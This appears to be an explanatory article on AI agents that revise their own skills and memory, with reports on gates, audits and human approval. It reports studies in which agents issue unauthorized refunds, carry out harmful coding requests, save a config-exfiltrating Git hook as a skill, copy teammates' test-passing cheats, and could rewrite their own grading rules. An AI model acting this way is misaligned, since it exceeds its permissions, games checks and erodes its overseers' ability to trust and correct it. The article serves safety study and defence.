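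Some revisions clearly did not produce lasting gains. An edit had to pass checks on its form and size, but nobody tested whether it improved the agent. In one GIMP task, the agent had to make an image's background transparent. The model wrote three skills from this task and kept revising one, about adding the channel that stores transparency. The agent succeeded in 2 of 35 rounds. It may have known what to do but clicked in the wrong place, which better instructions can't fix. A limit on edits would have saved effort. For example, the system could stop after five edits without a success and ask a person to look at the task.

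### Skills that evidence can refute

In *Skill-V* (October 2026), Ma, Qian and colleagues tried to make a skill's mistakes easier to find. Each skill has a version number, conditions for when it applies, and a checklist of things that should be visible in a transcript if the agent has followed the skill. Whether an attempt passes the checklist should predict whether it succeeds at the task.

The system corrects the checklist when the prediction is wrong. In a simulated household, one skill tells the agent to count the objects it needs and stop only when it has enough. One attempt passed the checklist even though the agent had collected only one of two objects, so a model rewrote the checklist to count distinct objects. Another checklist treated two identical actions in a row as a sign that the agent was stuck. After an attempt with two identical actions in a row succeeded, the model raised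 the limit to three.

Before accepting a revision, the system applies the old and new checklists to stored attempts. The new checklist's results must match the actual outcomes at least as often as the old one's, and it must not reject a larger share of the successes. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes it passes and the share of failures it rejects, must also be at least as high.

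Suppose the system has stored eight successes and four failures. The old checklist passes six of the successes and three of the failures, so it is wrong five times and has a balanced accuracy of (6/8 + 1/4) ÷ 2 = 50%. A new checklist that passes seven successes and one failure is wrong twice and scores (7/8 + 3/4) ÷ 2 ≈ 81%, so the system would accept it.

This test uses far less compute than SkillOpt's gate because the agent doesn't have to retry any tasks. But it only measures how well the checklist describes success. A revision can also change the skill's instructions, and the stored attempts can't show whether an agent would do better with the new ones.

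Skill-V completed 95.3% of the household tasks, but Ma and colleagues also trained the model's weights, so the skills don't account for the whole result. To measure the skills' effect, they kept the trained model fixed and changed only its library. It completed 78.6% of tasks with no skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one. New and revised skills therefore added about 6 percentage points, although the model may have adapted to the final library by training with it as it developed.

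When Ma and colleagues removed the gate, the system accepted 46 revisions and completed 75.0% of tasks. With the gate, it accepted ten and scored about 20 points higher. That difference is surprisingly large for 36 extra revisions, and the gate may not explain all of it. The two scores come from separate training runs, which can go well or badly by chance. Both scores also appear to be based on 64 tasks, the size of a validation batch, which would give the 75.0% score a standard error of about 5 points.

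Skill-V also depends heavily on keeping irrelevant skills away from the agent. When it chose skills only by their similarity to the task, it completed 71.9% of tasks. Checking each skill's conditions raised this to 89.1%, and having a model judge whether the skill applied raised it to 95.3%. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) also found that exposing agents to many skills can interfere with their learning. This could become a bigger problem for Skill-V over time, since its library grew from 55 entries to 205 and it never deletes skills, only narrows the conditions of bad ones.

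The stored attempts can also keep the agent from adapting after the world has changed, because a new rule may be right now and still do badly on old evidence. In the simulated market, after a rule had reversed, SkillBoost rejected a candidate skill that gained 12 points on the new task because it did worse on an old one. Ma and colleagues suggest giving evidence less weight as it ages.

### Banning skills with low success rates

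*HOMER* (Ji, Ye and colleagues, July 2026), an agent that answers questions about long videos, does remove skills. After every 64 questions, the system looks for patterns in what worked and what failed, and it turns a pattern into a skill once the pattern has appeared at least eight times. It then tracks how often the agent answers correctly when using each skill, and bans any skill whose rate falls below a running baseline.

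The agent got 27.4% of 1,276 questions right with this mechanism switched off and 30.6% with it on. The gap grew in the second half of the run, as one would expect if useful skills were accumulating. The agent answered each question before the system could learn from it, so it wasn't repeating practiced tasks. The gain is still uncertain, because 3.2 points is less than two standard errors if the runs were independent. Ji and colleagues switched only the whole mechanism on or off, so their comparison can't isolate how much the bans contributed.

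The bans may remove the wrong skills, because some questions are harder than others. The system banned every skill it had made for general-knowledge questions. With the mechanism on, the agent got 21.1% of those questions right, compared with 44.2% of questions about people. If the baseline is an average over all questions, a general-knowledge skill could raise accuracy from 15% to 21% and still be banned, while a useless skill for questions about people could be kept. One of the two most active skills was for questions about people. The agent answered correctly 42.0% of the times it used that skill, slightly below its 44.2% on all questions about people.

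It would be fairer to withhold each skill from a random sample of the questions it matches, say a fifth, and to ban it only if the agent did no worse without it.

### A small test of durability

A team can apply these lessons without building a benchmark. Suppose it has a few months of past work for the agent to learn from and 100 new tasks held out from both the editor and the gate.

1. **Include an agent with no skills.** Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *EvoGuard*, had a model rewrite a skill after every task. Adopting every rewrite raised success on household tasks from 36.7% to 45.5% for two smaller models. But on science tasks it lowered success from 10.2% to 9.4%, and on programming problems from 26.1% to 25.7%. Comparing only skilled agents with one another would have hidden this.
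2. **Freeze several versions.** The team could run the original skill and versions 1, 10 and 30 in the same week. If version 10 beats version 30, the later edits did harm.
3. **Change some of the new tasks.** Half could resemble past work, while the rest might involve a new client or a different form. The team should also repeat the test when it changes models. In the market study, SkillBoost's skills from a large model added 1.96 points to one smaller model and 0.03 to another.
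4. **Repeat the revisions in several orders.** The team could shuffle the past work three ways and revise the original skill from scratch each time. This is probably the most expensive step, but a result from one order may say more about the order than the method.
5. **Count the cost of revising.** This includes validation and longer prompts as well as writing the edits. SkillOpt used 36 million more tokens in the market study than the agent that never revised, and only about 3 million of them went on writing edits.

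With three orders, testing versions 1, 10 and 30 would take 900 runs. Running the original skill and the agent with no skills three times each would add 600. If the agent passes about half the tasks and the runs are independent, the average gain of version 30 over the original would have a standard error of about 4 points. A team could detect a gain of 10 points this way, but not a gain of 3.

Revisions could take less compute if the gate didn't need new runs of the agent at each update. Wang and colleagues trained a small model that instead reads two versions of a skill and chooses the better one. On held-out validation pairs where one version was a rewrite of the other, it chose correctly 86% of the time. However, someone first has to score a large collection of skills to train the model.

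Whether a gain is worth paying for also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a team spends $300 on revisions and the agent then completes five more of every 100 tasks. If the gain lasts for 1,000 tasks, the team gets 50 extra completions at $6 each, but if it disappears after 200 tasks, the team gets only ten, at $30 each.

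## How stored lessons can make an agent less safe

Revised skills may help a support agent resolve more tickets but also lead it to break its employer's rules. A test that counts only resolved tickets won't detect these violations.

Suppose an online shop allows refunds within 30 days of purchase, and a manager has to approve any later ones. The shop's agent learns from customers' ratings. The lesson "refunds end complaints quickly" could go through the revision loop like this:

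1. **Collect traces.** A customer complains about a kettle bought 50 days ago. The agent refunds it by mistake and gets five stars. The system saves the conversation and the rating, but not what the refund cost the shop.
2. **Diagnose.** A model compares sessions with high and low ratings. It finds, correctly, that complaints ending in a refund took fewer messages and earned more stars.
3. **Propose an edit.** The model adds a line to the skill for complaints, telling the agent to offer a refund early.
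4. **Pass a gate.** The system reruns some old complaints with a simulated customer who rates the replies. The average rating rises from 3.9 to 4.5, so the gate accepts the edit.
5. **Deploy.** The agent now gives refunds that no manager has approved, some of them to people who only wanted a delivery date. Their high ratings support the lesson in the next round.

The rise in ratings is real, so a larger validation set wouldn't have stopped this edit. The gate needs a second measurement, such as the share of complaints in which the agent gives an unauthorized refund. A gate that checks only ratings would accept the edit even if that share rose from 1% to 30%.

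### The first study of misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave the first systematic account of this problem, which they call misevolution. They examined changes to four parts of an agent: its model, memory, tools and workflow.

Models that trained on data they had generated themselves became less safe in every case tested. In a test of tool use, agents received a harmless task that called for a new tool, then a similar task with a hidden security risk. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In a test of workflows, software searched for a better way to organize an agent's coding work, and the agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow wrote three answers and picked one, so it could select a detailed malicious program over a harmless imitation.

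The first memory experiment used a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarized the strategies it had used. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. It carried out 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

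The second experiment is closer to the refund example. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw past actions and the feedback on them, then received a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had received good feedback before but now harmed the user or the business. In one case, the agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. None of the models acted unsafely without this history.

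The researchers wrote these memories to create the temptation, so the 60% figure doesn't show how often this happens in practice. They also let an agent build its own memory over 100 rounds of simulated customer service, testing it on ten requests every ten rounds. It stayed about as safe until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The test was small, but it suggests that a single incident can be enough to make an agent less safe.

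### Harmless experience and harmful requests

The coding experiment did not show whether the strategies themselves lowered the refusal rate or any longer context would have done the same. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models. The agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests.

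On all three benchmarks, all seven models carried out more harmful requests after gathering experience. On one set of web tasks, the rate of compliance rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another test, of five models, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful web requests and Claude 17%, so the extra length explains little of the rise.

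Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to what the memories contain. Notes from successful tasks describe how to get things done but include little about when to stop. Retrieving more of these notes made GPT-4o less safe, even though each note was harmless by itself.

However, some of the rise is a gain in ability. The researchers read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For Claude in the simulated household, 39% of these cases occurred mainly because the notes corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent had previously failed at those harmful tasks because it couldn't write a valid command. Its willingness to carry out harmful requests may not have changed in these cases, but its improved ability to do so should still worry an owner.

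### Newer models with an unrevised twin

By September 2026, researchers had found similar problems in newer models. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each agent revised its files during ordinary tasks. The researchers then froze each agent and compared it with a copy that had never revised its files.

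The agents that revised their files completed 47.2% of the final tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. They also behaved unsafely in 43.9% of those tasks, for example by disclosing private details or skipping a confirmation. The twins never did, because the researchers searched for tasks in which the revised agent failed and the twin stayed safe, rewriting each task up to five times.

A fairer comparison includes every task version tried in the search. The revised agents failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the twins failed in 833 (24%). In 242 cases only the twin failed, so revision sometimes coincided with safer behavior. The 8-point gap probably still overstates the risk in normal use, because the search looked for tasks that would expose unsafe behavior in the revised agents.

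In the selected tasks, revising tools and skills led to failures more often (55.8%) than revising memory (37.1%) or the agent's general instructions (38.8%). One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the agent turned on an option, so every later task that used the tool without that option could expose them.

In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), agents with memory also committed more safety violations than an agent without memory processing the same ordinary emails. But the kinds of email changed over time, so the violation counts alone can't show whether the risk grew as memories accumulated.

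### Unsafe steps inside useful skills

*Practice Makes Unsafe* describes a user who asks a coding agent to write a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when programmers use Git. The user wants the hook to send local configuration files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address. The agent saves the procedure as a skill. Later, someone asks only for the project's standard hooks, and the agent again writes one that sends out the files.

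The researchers tested this pattern with four agents, Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all running on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent alternated between malicious and harmless tasks while one of several methods revised its skills. It then did three harmless tasks in a new session, with only the skills carried over. All 21 combinations of agent and method produced unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session.

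The average rate of harm in the new session was 13.1%, and it fell to 1.5% when the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones. This need not contradict Zhao and colleagues' result, because they gave agents harmful requests at the end, while these agents received only harmless ones. Together, the results suggest that harmless experience makes an agent more likely to carry out a harmful request, but seldom makes it do serious damage when nobody asks for any. Das and colleagues did find failures after harmless tasks, but they had searched for them and also counted subtler faults, such as sharing more than a recipient needed.

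SkillOpt caused no harm in the new session with any of the four agents, according to the study's main judge. Its gate doesn't fully explain this result, because SkillOpt had still saved unsafe skills with OpenClaw that would apply very broadly. The agent never loaded them, but a different set of later tasks might have triggered them.

An agent can also save untrusted text, such as an instruction hidden in a web page, to its memory store and later treat it as trusted. The precaution Anthropic documents is to make a shared store read-only.

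### Lessons that spread beyond their original task

A lesson can cause trouble even if it contains nothing malicious. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user's request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up led agents to skip it in high-stakes tasks too, and a request to be kind led them to approve incorrect work. Both requests were reasonable in context, but the agents didn't keep track of where each one applied.

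The refund lesson could go wrong in the same way. A manager may tell the agent to refund everyone affected by a faulty batch of kettles. If the stored note leaves out the batch, it becomes a rule to refund every kettle. Warp's advice to turn comments into general principles makes this mistake easier to make, so an owner might require every note to include the situation it came from. The scenarios in *The Memory Trap* were designed to produce harm, and most of the models came from one family, so it isn't clear how often agents lose this context in ordinary work.

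### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating among agents that could see one another's work. The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete.

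Vaid found that 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which automatically labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The cheating carried over to new tasks within the same conversation. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

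These agents learned by observing one another, not by loading a skill that one of them had written, so applying the result to shared skill files is an inference. Vaid treats the lasting effect of a cheat in shared memory as an open question. In support of the inference, 72 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. The evidence against it is that when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the cheating rate on the second problem was 39%, close to the 32% for agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat. The notes may have left out the cheat, whereas a skill that included the code might pass it on.

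Labeling a cheat as rejected helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. If skills spread cheating in a similar way, a system should mark the cheating code as a failure and also remove it from the files that agents read.

Models also differ a lot in how often they cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But *The Memory Trap*, which used the same benchmark, found that stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheated more when they had memory. The two experiments gave the models different material to read, so a model that resists a teammate's example may still follow a misleading note.

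### What an owner can read, delete and retest

The main reply to these concerns is that the lessons are written down. An owner can search a memory store for "refund" and delete the bad rule, which isn't possible with a habit trained into a model's weights. Anthropic's log of changes also lets the owner trace the rule to the session it came from and check for other notes from that session.

There is some evidence that changing the files works. In Shao and colleagues' 40 cases, the same models behaved safely without the memories, so deleting the memories would remove the problem, but it would also remove anything useful the agent had learned. Telling the agents instead to treat memories as references and decide for themselves reduced unsafe choices only from 71.8% to 51.4%. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tested nine models with misleading memories, likewise found that safety instructions gave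 limited protection and that correcting the memory worked better.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* tested a more selective method with OpenClaw. One model looks for unsafe steps in each new skill, and another deletes or narrows them. The system also retires skills linked to harm in later tasks. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version that checked whether each repair preserved the skill's usefulness reduced harm to 5.3% and kept completion at 52.0%. Even a version guided only by usefulness reduced harm to 8.0%, and it raised completion to 72.0%. With that version, the agent still loaded unsafe skills in 30.7% of tasks, so harm might have returned in other tasks.

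Someone has to recognize a lesson as harmful before they can delete it. A search for suspicious words would miss "Offer a refund early", which looks like ordinary customer service. Das and colleagues instead used software to monitor Kimi K2.5's reasoning for signs of risk. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. For tools and skills, it caught only 55% of the harmful outputs, because the reasoning could look harmless when the fault was in the tool.

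An owner can also rerun a fixed set of safety tests after each revision. Shao and colleagues' regular tests detected the collapse at round 60, though the researchers used them to measure the decline, not to trigger a rollback. Ten tests are too few to reliably detect a smaller change. If a new lesson makes an agent act unsafely 5% of the time, the chance that ten independent tests all miss it is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%, compared with 0.6% for 100 tests.

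The tests need to include legitimate requests too. When Zhao and colleagues let agents store examples of refusals, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless tasks. A shop that tests only for unauthorized refunds might end up with an agent that refuses every refund.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, also points out that a complete log of revisions can fail to reveal drift if the standard for choosing revisions has changed too. If the shop's agent can edit its own grading instructions, it might add that a fast refund counts as good service, and unauthorized refunds would then pass the test. The owner should keep the safety tests and their grading rules where the agent can't change them.

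## What human approval catches and what it misses

A shop manager who read the line "offer a refund early" before it took effect could have deleted it, even if the shop had no test for unauthorized refunds. Many owners rely on this kind of judgment. How well it protects them depends on when the person reviews the change and whether the fault is visible in what they read.

### When a person steps in

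| When the person acts | What this can prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edit, by choosing whose feedback counts | Lessons from people or bots who shouldn't set the rules | Little time, but the agent learns nothing from those it ignores |
| At each edit, before it takes effect | A bad line reaching any task | Minutes per edit, and good edits wait in a queue |
| After a rewrite, by comparing the new memory store with the old one | A bad rewrite reaching any task | Hours for a large store |
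| After automatic adoption, by auditing and rolling back | Damage that goes on for months | Little time, but the agent uses bad edits until somebody finds them |

Choosing whose feedback counts takes the least time, because one decision applies to every later edit. If the shop had told its improver to ignore star ratings on refunds, it would probably never have learned the bad lesson. But good feedback can still lead to a bad edit, as when Warp's agent turned a comment about clear requirements into a rule that also covered unclear ones. *SkillsVote* (2026), a system for managing skills, restricts its evidence automatically. It learns nothing from a task if only a person can judge the result and nobody is available to do it.

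Approving each edit works best when the reviewer can read the whole change. After a dream, an owner can compare two versions of the memory store, but that involves far more text. An Anthropic memory store can hold 2,000 notes. At 15 seconds a note, reading a full store takes more than eight hours, so most people would skim it.

Auditing takes less time because the auditor can read a sample. Suppose a company's agents adopt 200 edits in a week and ten of them are harmful. An auditor who reads 20 at random will find one of the ten on average. Rolling back that edit repairs the file, but it doesn't recover any money the agent has already refunded. Auditing therefore suits files whose mistakes are easy to undo. It also gives the owner a rough estimate of how many of the improver's edits are harmful.

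### Twenty hours a week

A company with forty agents, each proposing five edits a week, has 200 edits to approve. At six minutes each, that takes

40 × 5 × 6 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours a week,

which is half of a full-time job. Six minutes is enough to read the changed lines and perhaps the comment that prompted them, but not to look through a long transcript or rerun a task. If the reviewer can spare only five hours, each edit gets 90 seconds. The load also doubles if the agents double in number or learn twice as often, while the reviewer's week stays the same length.

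Programmers already have this problem with code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write. Other agents now do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded reviews on 71% of agent-written pull requests, but only agents had commented on 58% of those. People therefore commented on about 30% of all the agent-written pull requests, though they may have read others without commenting.

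### What people catch in similar work

The best measurements of human reviewers come from tasks related to reviewing skill edits. Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

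Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, though part of that fall may be because testers who click quickly get through more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers stopped only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

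Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk. People do much better when they are looking for threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an informal browser game in which players decided which commands to allow. The average player caught about two thirds of the dangerous ones.

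Reviewers may also look more closely at a skill edit than at a command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, and a plan, like a skill edit, describes what the agent will do. Some of those users probably just changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they caught. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that plans and line-by-line comparisons give reviewers the most information, whereas most approval requests show a single raw command.

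Earlier good advice can make people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Someone who has just approved ten good edits in a row to an agent's skills is in much the same position.

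Training people to use AI doesn't solve this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians' diagnostic accuracy was 14 points lower than the other half's.

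Developers who review code carefully may not be as careful about an agent's other work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. These habits are self-reported, but the results give an owner little reason to assume that a team with strict code review will be equally strict about its agents' notes.

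The closest test on skill edits, in Piao, Wang and Chen's *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), used a model as the reviewer and had it score skills from their text alone. The model ranked finished skills in the same order as the test results in 108 of 126 pairs, but it predicted the effect of single edits poorly. In one SkillOpt run, it judged two edits harmful, but only one lowered the score on new tasks, by 5 points, while the other raised it by 10. A human expert might do better, but would have only the same text to judge from.

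### Three faults that look fine on the page

Suppose a model tidies an invoicing skill and leaves out the line saying that a client's portal rejects filenames with spaces. If the model had changed only a few lines, a comparison of the old and new versions would show the deletion in red. After a full rewrite, nearly every line is red or green, so the reviewer will probably read the new version by itself, where nothing suggests a line is missing. Models in Guo and colleagues' rewriting study lost this kind of detail most often.

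Asking another model whether anything is missing may not help. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI judges that checked clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. The judges had to score a flawed note below an intact copy, and guessing would give a result of 0.5. They achieved 0.79 to 0.94 when the researchers had added or altered something, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact had been removed. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. People may not share this weakness, since the paper cites another experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

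The second fault is a series of sensible edits that add up to drift. The shop's skill says that a manager must approve refunds more than 30 days after purchase. Three edits arrive over two months:

1. Count the 30 days from delivery, because customers can't test a kettle before it arrives.
2. If the delivery date is missing, use the date the customer gives, because looking it up delays the reply.
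3. Don't ask customers for proof of something they have already explained, because several have complained about this.

A reasonable manager could approve each of these changes. Together, they let anyone whose delivery record is missing get a refund by naming a recent date. The rule about managers is still in the file word for word, so a script that checks for deleted rules would find nothing wrong. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it could easily miss the problem too.

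The third fault is a plausible lesson with no support in the record. A model might write that a client pays faster when the invoice arrives before the 20th. Many companies pay their bills on a fixed day each month, so this sounds like something the agent has learned, even if none of its sessions mention it. A bookkeeper who knows the client could object, but anyone else would have to search the transcripts to find out that nothing in them supports the lesson.

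A good explanation can make such a lesson more persuasive. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 people, most of them master's students, to choose between pairs of AI-written fixes for real security flaws. Apart from correctness, they favored clear explanations of how a fix removed the flaw. A clear explanation helps a reviewer check a fix, but a model can also write one for a lesson it has made up.

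A more common version of this fault may be a lesson that is broader than its evidence. In Piao and colleagues' SkillOpt run, a skill included an instruction to create a summary file when a task required one. The harmful edit changed it to always create one. The edit was based on real failures, but they came only from tasks that needed the file.

### Small edits and protected lines

Small edits make omissions easier to see and let a reviewer reject one change without losing the rest. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study of AI tools that predict whether a conference will accept a paper, needed rewrites that left each paper's claims unchanged. None of 28 whole-paper rewrites passed the study's checks. Some had altered hedges, and others had described planned work as completed. Of the single-paragraph edits that the researchers could check, 70.5% passed.

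The model needn't have been any more careful with single paragraphs. If each paragraph independently has a 70.5% chance of surviving intact, a ten-paragraph document has a chance of

0.705¹⁰ ≈ 3%.

The advantage of small edits is that somebody can discard the bad ones and keep the others.

*MedSkill-E²* (2026), a system that revises skills for medical agents, turns this into a set of checks that run before any test. It limits how many lines an edit can add and delete, and requires that protected passages can still be found afterwards. A separate review then checks whether the original materials support the change and whether the edit has wrongly altered when a rule applies. The last check is meant to catch mistakes like the one with the summary file.

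But small edits also require more approvals, and all three refund edits were small. An owner can check for slow drift by comparing the current skill with the original once a month, or by asking what the whole file now allows a customer to do. Ideally, someone who didn't approve the individual edits would do this, because the approver has already accepted the reason for each one.

### Receipts and replays

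In *Dreams on Paper* (2026), the abstract of a November talk at QCon San Francisco, Brian Douglas of the software company Paper Compute proposes that every lesson carry a "receipt", a link to the session, turn and outcome that produced it. A reviewer could then open the relevant moment instead of searching through a hundred transcripts, and would be suspicious of a lesson without one.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers would use such links. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments in which people engaged more in checking an AI's advice when checking took less effort or more was at stake. The link should lead to the record itself, not just to the model's account of it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, showing people the reasons for an AI's advice doesn't reliably reduce over-reliance and can increase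 their trust in wrong answers. It is uncertain whether receipts would improve approval in practice. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists the value of such records for reviewing AI-written code among the questions that still need study.

A receipt also can't show that a lesson is right. Fable 5's doubtful rule for catching a Magikarp came from a real session. Opening the link also takes time. Two extra minutes for each of 200 edits would add almost seven hours to the reviewer's week.

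Second, Douglas proposes replaying the old task with the lesson applied. He argues that if the improvement holds across several models and kinds of agent software, the lesson applies to the workflow and not just to "one lucky run".

*EVISKILL* tests a similar idea. It links each edit to the part of the session that prompted it, recreates the situation just before that point, and lets the agent continue with the edited skill. A model then compares the new attempt with the old one. Between 21% and 43% of edits were not accepted on their first replay, depending on the benchmark, even though each came from a real session. The system tried to repair 71 of these edits, and 63 then passed. Removing the replay step lowered the final scores of three GPT models by an average of 2.5 to 4.6 points, depending on the benchmark.

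One successful replay is weak evidence that a lesson helps if the agent sometimes succeeds without it. An agent that passes a task half the time without the lesson will also pass half the time with a worthless one, and will pass four replays in a row about 6% of the time. Running the task four times with the lesson and four times without it gives a fairer comparison, but 200 edits a week would then require 1,600 runs.

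Real work is also harder to replay than a benchmark. An agent can't send a client the same invoice eight times, so the owner needs a test copy of the portal and the data as they were that day. Even a perfect replay shows only that the lesson works on the task it came from. The edit about summary files raised the training score by 5 points but lowered the score on new tasks by 5, so replaying the old tasks might well have made it look good.

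### Fewer edits, more time for each

Running tests before review can reduce the number of edits the reviewer has to read. If replay removed 40% of the 200 edits, reading the other 120 would take 12 hours instead of 20. The reviewer would save less time if a model repaired the failed edits and sent them back.

A test can also show the reviewer where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 physicians diagnose six cases, again with errors planted in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The true effect could plausibly be between 1 and 14 points, but the result suggests that a warning about a particular case can restore some of the scrutiny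 people lose when they see an AI's advice.

Longer AI-written reviews seem less useful. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an experiment in which these reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems in code, but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. Models can also miss faults that only a specialist would recognize. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. For bugs that broke a convention in a field such as insurance or aviation maintenance, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. An owner who lets a model screen edits should still send edits about specialist rules to somebody who knows the field.

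Stricter approval for riskier changes makes better use of the reviewer's time. Suppose 20 of the 200 edits concern payments, permissions or safety rules. The reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of these and six minutes on each of 18 edits picked at random from the other 180:

20 × 20 + 18 × 6 = 508 minutes, or about 8.5 hours.

The risky edits get more than three times as much attention as before, and the total time falls by more than half. Some engineers already divide their work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one who lets Claude write all his code without asking for approval, but checks each review Claude writes of a colleague's pull request.

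The weak point is deciding which edits are risky. "Don't ask customers for proof of something they have already explained" sounds like a rule about manners, so it would probably have only a one-in-ten chance of landing in the random sample. If the shop assigned risk by what the file controls rather than by the edit's wording, every change to the refund skill, including this one, would get the full 20 minutes.

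### Responsibility and scrutiny

Human approval has benefits besides catching errors. When an agent refuses a refund it should have given, the customer needs somebody who can explain the rule and change it. A named approver can do this and has a personal reason to keep the file in good order. Reviewing also teaches people what their agents do. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what programmers write about the subject, describes a vicious circle in which pressure from large amounts of AI-written code leads to shallower reviews, and people who review less closely lose some of their ability to review well.

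Some evidence also suggests that skills improve when projects maintain them like other files. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared old and revised skills from software projects. Agents using the revised versions took the required action more often, and their final work was modestly more correct. The comparison can't show how much approval contributed, because maintainers may write good edits as well as reject bad ones.

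Critics reply that people can keep approving changes after they stop examining them closely. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, written when Anthropic put the approval rate at 93%, argues that many of these approvals aren't meaningful reviews. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. A reviewer with 90 seconds for each edit is responsible for rules they had no time to examine, and colleagues who see the approval may check less carefully.

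Both arguments are sound, and they conflict only if responsibility requires a person to approve every edit. A named owner could decide which feedback counts, approve every change to a few important files, audit a sample of the rest, and take responsibility for what the agent does. The owner can also test how well approval works by adding ten harmful edits to a month's queue and removing them before any agent loads them. The 20 hours a week of review may be worthwhile if the reviewer stops eight, but if the reviewer stops only one, as Anthropic's testers would have at their average rate, most of those hours should go to tests and audits.
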